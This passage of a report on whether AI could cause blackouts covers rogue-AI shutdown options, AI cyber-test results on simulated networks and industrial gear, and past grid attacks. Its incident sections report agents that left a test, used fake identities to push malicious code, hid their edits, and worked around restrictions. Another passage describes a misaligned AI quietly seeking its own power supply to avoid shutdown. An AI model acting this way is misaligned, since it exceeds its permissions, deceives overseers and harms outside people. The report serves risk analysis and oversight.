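The US government already relies on that backup. During a winter storm in January 2026, an emergency order described in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) let the Texas grid operator direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort. The department estimated then that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused nationwide, Click2Houston (2026) reported. In July, the department told East Coast data centres to run their generators too so that residents could use their air conditioning, according to Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026). These measures help the grid because the computers can keep running without it. To stop an AI, someone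 would have to shut off the generators and batteries as well, which probably means going to the building.

Cutting power to a whole region could shut down several sites running the AI at once, including some that officials don't know about. But it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the telephones people need to manage the crisis, while the best-protected data centres would keep running on diesel for two days. A regional blackout makes sense only if the danger is extreme and the AI is known to be confined to that region.

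### What RAND's more drastic options would cost

If an AI had already spread around the world, local power cuts wouldn't be enough to stop it. In a study for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI that threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers, which no present system can do.

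The most destructive way to stop an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody knows how well this would work, since a building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more harm to power lines and transformers than to the chips. In that case, if it stopped the AI at all, it would do so by causing an enormous blackout, which would also leave people without the power and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear states could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

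Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. It would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control, military operations and many industrial control systems. Of the several methods Vermeer considers, he finds it more feasible to target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run nine of the twelve operators at its top level. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But a capable AI could store the addresses and keep operating, and even a successful shutdown would only contain it. People would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to organise the work.

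His third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needed, and others would find and delete it. This would do the least damage to society if it worked, but such programs don't exist yet, and one strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

Vermeer left out cutting power to data centres because he was looking for measures with global reach. He thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if officials can identify the targets. His main conclusion is that none of the three global options is reliable, so prevention and planning matter more.

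Smith and colleagues report that players in the RAND exercises they ran wanted to shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems rather than everything at once. The players judged the government's ability to do this poor, and some thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines.

### Electricity as a lever for governing AI

Some proposals would use the electricity supply as leverage over AI companies long before an emergency. A large data centre needs a grid connection, which takes years to arrange and is hard to hide. A government could make the connection conditional on the company disclosing what kinds of AI the site will run, who can use it and how to shut it down. It could then require inspections, or refuse extra power to a site if the company had broken its promises. Quebec's public utility already treats cryptocurrency miners as a special class of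 customer. It can order them to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

Texas has taken a first step towards being able to cut data centres' grid power in an emergency, though the aim is to protect the grid. In July 2026 its regulators ordered one data centre to be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes, using a physical breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reports. The order concerns the power the site draws from the grid, so it wouldn't necessarily stop the computers.

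In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare an off switch for AI to the emergency systems that halt a refinery in dangerous conditions, and consider how one might work at each layer of AI technology. Rosenfeld's (2026) more radical blog post, *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, suggests fitting the power inputs of important hardware with mechanical breakers that trip automatically and have no internet connection. An AI couldn't hack such a breaker over a network, but the breaker could trip by mistake or because somebody faked the emergency. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals mostly settle who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

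All these levers are strongest against large, visible sites and weak against small or foreign ones. They can also encourage companies to avoid the grid. Thomas suggests that the Texas disconnection law may have sped up the building of private power stations there, although companies build them mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. That wait can be seven years in northern Virginia, and a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year.

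A misaligned AI would have a stronger reason to want its own power supply, because whoever can cut its power can shut it down. It could seek one without attacking anything. If it advised a data-centre company, it could recommend on-site generators, larger fuel stores and automated control of the breakers. The company would have sound commercial reasons to agree, and its managers would struggle to tell this from ordinary good advice. But building power stations takes years and involves many people, so an AI that needed them before causing a blackout would have to wait, which would give its developers longer to notice a problem. The developers could also keep the ability to cut its power by having a breaker at each site that only a person can operate, by hand, and that disconnects the batteries and generators along with the grid.

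## What AI systems have done and can do in tests

To cause a blackout, an AI would need both the skill and something that led it to try. The evidence on skill comes from tests in which people tell an AI system to attack a simulated network. The evidence on what AI systems do unprompted comes from a handful of incidents in 2026, when models acted against real people and computers without being asked. Success in the tests doesn't show that a model would attack anything on its own initiative, and a model that oversteps its task may be far from skilled enough to disturb a grid.

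### Two simulated networks

Some of the most useful public results come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence skills. AISI gives an AI agent a goal and some tools, lets it work alone, and records how far it gets along an attack path that experts built into the network.

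AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network of about 20 machines. The agent has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, it models an attempt to disrupt a power plant's control software, so it is closer than "The Last Ones" to an attack on a grid.

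*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the office range, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when each could use 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. On Cooling Tower, which was much harder, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

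In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the test The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed another test, Cooling Tower. These failures are weak evidence about the models' ability to attack industrial systems, because both models got stuck in the office part of the simulated network before reaching the control system, as The Decoder also notes.

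A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even 30% would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 83% of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

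AISI also gives models shorter tasks, which it measures by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI doesn't know whether the trend has become faster, partly because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and these models complete nearly all of its long tasks.

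### Zero Energy

The two original ranges had planted weaknesses and little security, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest is Zero Energy, which, despite its name, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power grid. AISI didn't plant any route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models beat the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

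The table puts AISI's results in order. A dash means that the results described here don't cover that combination.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February 2026 | Early 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average | 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps on average | – |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved | – |
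| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | Solved in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | Solved in all 12 runs |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agents, given only an objective, formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. A run typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, money would hardly limit anyone with access to the models without their safeguards.

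Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the range's security design. It responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to its *Cyber chief*, the agency had already warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

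Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A set-up error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Other differences could have made the range either easier or harder to attack than a real network. It was small and tidy, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate and that often makes their networks easier to break into. Zorz adds that a human guiding the agent, or a larger budget, might have improved its results.

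AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which the public versions keep. OpenAI says that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those refusals would frustrate a casual user, but a determined one could keep rephrasing the request. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

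Other assessments of GPT-6 Astra agree that it is dangerous but differ on how capable it is. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. However, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" when it tested the model.

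Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports average success rates by skill. The model scored 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was nearly unchanged, at 52% compared with 51%. If evasion here means avoiding detection, as it usually does in this field, the model improved least at the skill that matters most on a network that people are monitoring. AISI's ranges would barely reveal that weakness, because they don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms.

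### Tests on industrial equipment

Zero Energy tests skill against office-type systems. Evidence about industrial equipment comes more from companies, which often sell security products or services.

In October 2025, more than 1,000 teams entered a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. One team was an AI system called CAI, made by Alias Robotics. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who work for Alias Robotics, report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that CAI solved 32 of the 34 tasks and finished sixth, although they stopped it after 24 hours. It held first place between the seventh and eighth hours and was the first to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. The top three teams eventually solved 33 tasks each.

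People fetched CAI's tasks, submitted its answers and gave it small hints, and it also used every official hint. Most of the tasks involved examining evidence, such as event logs, recorded network traffic and malicious programs, which is closer to what a defender does after a break-in than to running an attack. The result shows that more than a year ago an AI could make sense of industrial data as well as very good human teams could, but not that CAI could have taken over a working plant.

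In an earlier project that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention, CAI targeted a manufacturer's real heat pumps and gained the ability to change their settings remotely. Alias Robotics told the manufacturer and the Spanish authorities, but the weaknesses were still there more than 120 days later. One household's heat pump is too small to affect a grid, but slow repairs like this give others time to find the same weaknesses.

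In 2026, the security company Frenos tested only whether AI models could plan an attack on an industrial system. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32% of attempts, compared with 36% for the best foreign model with downloadable weights and 5% for the best American one.

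Frenos hasn't named the models, so outsiders can't tell why the results vary so much. Some models may have refused more often. Frenos also sells security products to the companies it is warning, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. The models only had to write plans, so the test left out much of what goes wrong in a real attack, such as a machine that doesn't respond as expected.

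The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, let AI models operate equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and found other routes when blocked. In one case, a model started with access at the network's edge and reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes another test in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery.

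Together with the Cooling Tower result, these tests are good evidence that industrial controls are not too obscure for current AI systems. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system could successfully attack a defended power company, because each laboratory chose the equipment, the starting point and what counted as success.

### What separates a test result from a blackout

An intruder who wants to cut power through a grid's control systems usually has to get into a company's network, cross into its operational technology and know what to do there. The grid's protection systems must then fail to contain the damage. No test described here covered this whole sequence.

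AISI's first two ranges start with the agent already having access to the network, and they have no active defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0% to 55% of the time against AI defenders. Those attackers were older models than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, they suggest that a model's score on an undefended range overstates what it would achieve against a company that actively defends its network.

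The need to understand the physical process has been another obstacle for attackers. Someone who can open every file in a power station may still not know which valve matters or what the safety systems will do. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that industrial firms are asking public AI models for help with their control systems, and that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers eventually to benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models. In Booz Allen's laboratory, unfamiliar equipment didn't stop the models for long. But a few machines in a laboratory are simpler than a power station, and much simpler than a regional grid, where the effect of one failure depends on what hundreds of other plants and lines are doing at the time.

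A moderate success rate on one simulated plant doesn't imply a moderate chance of a blackout, because even a perfect Cooling Tower attack would affect only one plant. Operators plan for the sudden loss of their largest generator, so on most days customers wouldn't notice if one plant stopped. An attacker would have to cause several large failures close together. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, three particular attempts would all succeed less than 3% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because attempts wouldn't be independent. Plants often share equipment and software, so a method that worked at one might work at others.

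A failed attack can also do damage. Sabin points out that industrial systems may react badly to unexpected messages, so a clumsy attempt can interrupt a service. AI agents often work by trial and error, which is harmless on a test range, but on live equipment each error could have a physical effect, whatever the agent's purpose.

The results on office networks matter more for smart meters, because the head-end is partly an office system and disconnecting homes is one of its ordinary functions. Not understanding turbines or relays would therefore hinder an intruder much less there than in a power station, and a utility whose meters have remote off switches shouldn't assume that cutting off its customers requires knowledge of power engineering. None of these tests included a head-end, so the success rate against one is unknown.

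### The agents that left AISI's test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. The task was to solve a simulated network, and AISI had run it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the open internet that were outside the test and directed at real people or organisations.

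Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are hard to generalise from, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort. One agent left messages and accounts online for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

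In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain in public. It researched the maintainers who approved changes and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

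According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was still trying to solve the simulated network, but it used outside internet services to do so and reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI also says that one of the model's set-ups was briefly reachable from the internet but didn't work, and that there is no sign any outside system used it.

AISI had made this behaviour easier. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct.

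The incident gives some support to part of the argument from instrumental goals. The agent collected accounts, recruited other agents and hid its tracks without being asked, because these steps seemed useful for solving the task. This is how Omohundro expected systems with harmless goals to cause trouble. But no agent tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems, or attacked those systems. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted being shut down.

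The agent that edited its own record was still working on the task AISI had given it, but it wasn't open about overstepping that task. A utility therefore couldn't rely on such an agent's own report to find out what had happened, even if the agent had no aim beyond its assignment.

### Models in other companies' systems

AISI's case wasn't the only one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or other credentials. Many organisations leave such credentials exposed, so the models needed far less skill than they showed on Zero Energy.

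*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

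Anthropic calls this behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted in ways it didn't intend, which is a weaker claim than saying they had a lasting aim of their own. The models followed their instructions, but in the wrong place, and continued despite signs that should have stopped them. The same mistake could easily happen at a grid company, since operators train on simulators that closely resemble their real screens. An agent tested on such a simulator might treat the live system the same way.

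In October 2026, Anthropic reported a broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, according to *Fortune*, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police objected that detecting and reporting the tip had taken two months.

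These cases matter more for a utility than the break-ins do, because some happened during ordinary internal work rather than in a hacking test. If a utility tells an agent to reduce demand but forbids it to disconnect homes, an agent that works around restrictions might look for another system that lets it disconnect them. There is no sign that newer models have stopped working around restrictions. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond the limits of its tasks in independent tests, although OpenAI describes it as better at respecting them.

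### What unsanctioned action says about a blackout

The published accounts of these incidents concern software projects, websites and company systems, not electricity. In the cases that AISI and Anthropic explain in detail, the model was working on a task that people had given it. One sign that an AI had its own goal of causing a blackout might be that it worked towards an outage in several unrelated tasks that did not require one.

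The absence of such evidence is only mildly reassuring. A patient, misaligned AI that expected to be watched would avoid obvious attacks for now, so a clean record would fit either a harmless model or a misaligned one that was being careful. AISI can't say when its agents understood that they were affecting real people. The incidents are much better evidence about overreaching agents than about patient, misaligned ones.

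AISI's 10 runs in 122 should not be taken as the chance that an agent in a control room would misbehave, because AISI had told its agents to hack something and had removed their filters, whereas a utility would give an agent a legitimate job and keep the filters on. But a utility's agent might run thousands of times a year. If it ran 20 times a day and took one seriously harmful action in every 10,000 runs, the utility could expect such an action about every 16 months. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but testers would need tens of thousands of realistic runs to confirm that the true rate was even that low.

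An attack on smart meters could also leave less time to respond. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it, and staff then needed up to an hour to stop everything. That was soon enough because the worst attempt depended on approval of the code by a person, who refused. A command that disconnects homes can take effect at once, and the head-end may send it without anyone having to approve it.

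## What cyberattacks on power systems have achieved, and how AI changes their scale

Hackers first cut off power to a large number of customers in 2015. Nobody has documented a larger outage from a cyberattack since, and no cyberattack is known to have brought down a whole national grid. The people behind the best-known attempts worked for governments and had plenty of time and money. Their results show how hard such attacks are even for skilled people, and what AI would have to change to make them much worse.

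### The attacks so far

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, an American programme that studies attacks on industrial systems. The attackers had obtained valid login details and operated the breakers remotely, according to the US government alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (ICS-CERT, 2016).

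The attackers began studying the companies' systems about six months before the outage, according to an industry investigation summarised by the law firm Hunton. CyOTE traces the preparation back further, to deceptive emails in May 2014, nineteen months before the outage. SANS and E-ISAC, two of the bodies that investigated the attack, report that operators switched to manual control. Power returned within hours, but the control systems took much longer to recover, partly because the attackers had erased files needed to restore them. More than two months later, the affected sites still had to "run under constrained operations", according to Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016).

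A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, according to LMU's lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026). Some accounts give a figure of 225,000 customers for this attack, but that must be a mistake, because the American alert containing the figure came out in March 2016, nine months before the attack.

The 2016 outage was smaller, but the method was easier to repeat. The attackers wrote the breaker commands into software, whereas in 2015 several people had operated the breakers remotely by hand. The 2016 attackers also tried to disable some of the relays that protect equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024), programming errors contributed to the attack's failure. Ukrainian staff restored power by closing the breakers manually, although they couldn't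 see the full state of the system and risked damaging equipment.

The US government attributes both attacks to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In April 2022 the GRU tried again with newer malware. The attack affected nine substations, but Ukrainian defenders quickly detected and stopped it. That October, Russian hackers caused an outage, according to Mandiant, a security company that investigated it. They had been inside the utility's systems since at least June, and the outage coincided with a wave of missile strikes. Mandiant didn't say how many customers lost power.

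The Hacker News (2026) reports that a cyberattack on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, analyses two wipers, which are programs that destroy data. The attackers disrupted communications with the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity and the plant kept supplying heat.

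In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant that December. Its investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and they found a new method of attack involving a private mobile data network. An operator who doesn't know how intruders got in can't be sure of keeping them out, so a long investigation can delay a full recovery even when the power is on.

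The case of Venezuela is much less clear. Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, during the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. In an article, Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems. But American forces were also bombing targets that night, and without an official technical account it is hard to know how much of the outage hacking caused. The table therefore omits this case.

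In July 2026, a cyberattack forced a small British power facility to shut down for four days. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports that government officials confirmed the attack, which had links to Iranian hackers, and said it affected only one facility. The shutdown lasted longer than any Ukrainian outage of known duration, but a grid can easily replace the output of one small plant, so customers may not have noticed.

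A dash in the table means that the accounts described here give no figure or that none applies.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Duration | Known preparation | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 | Several hours | 6 to 19 months | Staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city | About one hour | – | Staff closed breakers by hand |
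| Ukraine, April 2022 | No confirmed outage | – | – | Defenders stopped the attack |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | – | – | About four months or more | – |
| Poland, December 2025 | None known | – | – | Generation and heat supply continued |
| British facility, July 2026 | None known | Facility shut for four days | – | – |

A lightning strike in Britain in August 2019 cut off nearly five times as many customers as the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, which took at least six months to prepare. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, but the senior energy official McDonnell interviewed thinks the threat is growing.

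### How a local loss spreads

The attackers in Ukraine opened breakers and caused local outages, but the rest of the grid kept running. In UC Santa Cruz (2024), the researcher Alvaro Cardenas warns that an attack that collapsed the whole grid would be far more dangerous, because an entire country would lose power for several days.

A local failure starts a cascade when the remaining equipment can't take on the load of what failed. Suppose four lines bring 1,200 megawatts into a city, each carrying 300 megawatts with a safe limit of 450. If one line fails, the other three carry 400 each and the failure doesn't spread, as the N-1 rule requires. If two fail together, the remaining two have to carry 600 each. They overheat, their relays disconnect them, and the city loses all 1,200 megawatts even though only two lines failed at first.

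Any generators in the city then face more demand than they can meet, so the frequency there falls and they may disconnect too. Outside the city, power stations have lost some of their customers, so the frequency rises. Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), in *Quantifying Improbability*, explain that a large, sudden imbalance travels through the whole interconnected grid and trips more relays. The grid may split into islands, areas that run separately on whatever generators they have left. An island keeps running if its supply roughly matches its demand, and otherwise it loses power.

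How far a cascading failure spreads depends on the day's demand, the available reserves and which lines are already out for maintenance. An attacker who can open some breakers can't easily predict whether a neighbourhood will lose power for an hour or a region will lose it for a day.

Operators can restore power much faster if the relays tripped the lines in time to prevent damage. They can reconnect a tripped line once they have checked it and can balance supply and demand on it. After the 2003 blackout in North America, most customers had power again in less than 48 hours and all of them within a week, according to Lee and colleagues.

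A damaged transformer has to be repaired or replaced, but few utilities have suitable spares for the largest ones, because they weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers usually build them to order. Security Magazine's *Thousands Could Die in Power Grid Attack* (2012) reports a warning from the American National Academy of Sciences that replacements could take years. The Academy also concluded that a terrorist attack on the grid could cause blackouts lasting weeks or months, and that hundreds or even thousands of people could die if they happened in extreme heat or cold.

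The war in Ukraine gives the clearest comparison between hacking a grid and bombing it. Russian missiles and drones damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 crucial high-voltage substations in government-held territory. The Congressional Research Service reports that the average household went without power for a total of five weeks between 10 October and the end of December 2022, about 40% of the time. The grid still didn't collapse. Russia's cyberattacks had far less effect, and none permanently damaged enough equipment to cause a widespread collapse.

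Hackers can also destroy control computers without harming the transformers and lines, as they did in 2015. Staff then have to operate the grid by hand, which is slower and riskier, but customers can still have power while engineers rebuild the computers.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper by Matthew van der Merwe for the research organisation GovAI, considers what it would take for an AI-enabled attack to cause $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for around a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

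A rough calculation gives the same answer. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack caused about 1.7 million person-hours of lost power, or one ten-thousandth as much, assuming each customer was a household of 2.5 people who lost power for three hours.

The report analyses two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading failure and then stop the grid from recovering. A simple cascade would not be enough, because operators can usually repair its effects within days. Van der Merwe finds no single technical step that blocks both routes. Attackers are limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate many different capabilities across dozens to hundreds of targets. The 2015 attackers had to coordinate attacks on three companies. A $100 billion attack would need people who could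 break into many more, understand the equipment at each, stay hidden and be ready at all of them at the same time.

GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier. The 2003 blackout cost an estimated $7 billion, or roughly $12 billion in today's money, so a $10 billion attack might leave tens of millions of people without power for a day or two. The attackers wouldn't have to destroy equipment or keep the grid down for a week, but they would still have to cause far more disruption than any known cyberattack has.

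The report advises against basing costly safeguards on the $100 billion scenario alone. An AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. Van der Merwe thinks the $10 billion level may be more useful for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards. This is sensible advice for AI companies, but utilities also have to worry about much smaller attacks. Cutting off power to half a million homes in winter could kill people and still fall far below both thresholds.

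An older and better-known estimate comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In the scenario, attackers damage 50 of almost 700 generators in the northeastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days that costs $243 billion (Fortune, 2015). In a harsher version, they damage twice as many and the cost reaches $1 trillion. The scenario leaves 93 million people without power in fifteen states and Washington, D.C., according to Insurance Journal.

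Lloyd's and GovAI imagine about the same number of people losing power, but Lloyd's estimates more than twice the cost for a shorter blackout. Its figure includes knock-on losses elsewhere in the economy, which are hard to estimate. Lloyd's wanted to know what insurers might have to pay in the worst case, and it described the attack as improbable.

Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to estimate how improbable the Lloyd's blackout is. They simulated attackers who had a fixed chance of success at each power station. When that chance was 20%, the attackers nearly always gained control of enough generation to start the blackout, provided they could use any number of generators. At 10% they failed much more often, and at 5% they almost never succeeded.

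Because the tipping point is sharp, a defence that stops most attacks may be enough to prevent a regional blackout, but a modest improvement in the attackers' skill could make a large difference. The model is crude, however. Lee and colleagues took the amount of generation needed to start a cascade from Lloyd's, and they describe that figure as little more than a guess. They ignored the chance that somebody would notice the attackers. They also treated plants as independent, which is too optimistic where they share equipment.

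Some experts doubt that a very large attack is realistic. Johansmeyer (2025) considers one extremely difficult and notes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. He also finds no significant civil unrest in the blackouts he compares, which suggests that an attacker who hoped to cause chaos might only cause inconvenience. Robert Knake, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, also thought an attack on the grid would be extremely difficult but not impossible. He expected it to take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a wide range of skills.

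The sceptics are right about the record so far, and their argument that outages can be reversed is strong as long as attackers only trip equipment. Their argument that attacks are difficult depends on how hard it is for people to assemble the team, and capable AI agents could change that. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2019 that federal assessments were too limited to show how large an outage a cyberattack could cause. Seven years later, estimates of outage size are still based on scenarios and simple models.

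### What real attackers do with AI

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI in campaigns around the world since at least October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes the tools as AI agents that plan and carry out the steps of a break-in and can work on many targets at once. In the campaigns known so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

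The warning mentions "multiple critical infrastructure sectors", but the sectors it names are government and law enforcement, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). An FBI notice in November about one such tool, ARTEX, listed energy among ten targeted industries. Energy companies include oil and gas firms, though, and a hacker who targets a power company may only want its data. As these reports describe them, neither notice mentions a power cut.

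The American cybersecurity agency CISA went a little further that week, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It gave no number and didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA said the tools let attackers use familiar methods faster and against more organisations at once, but don't give them new methods.

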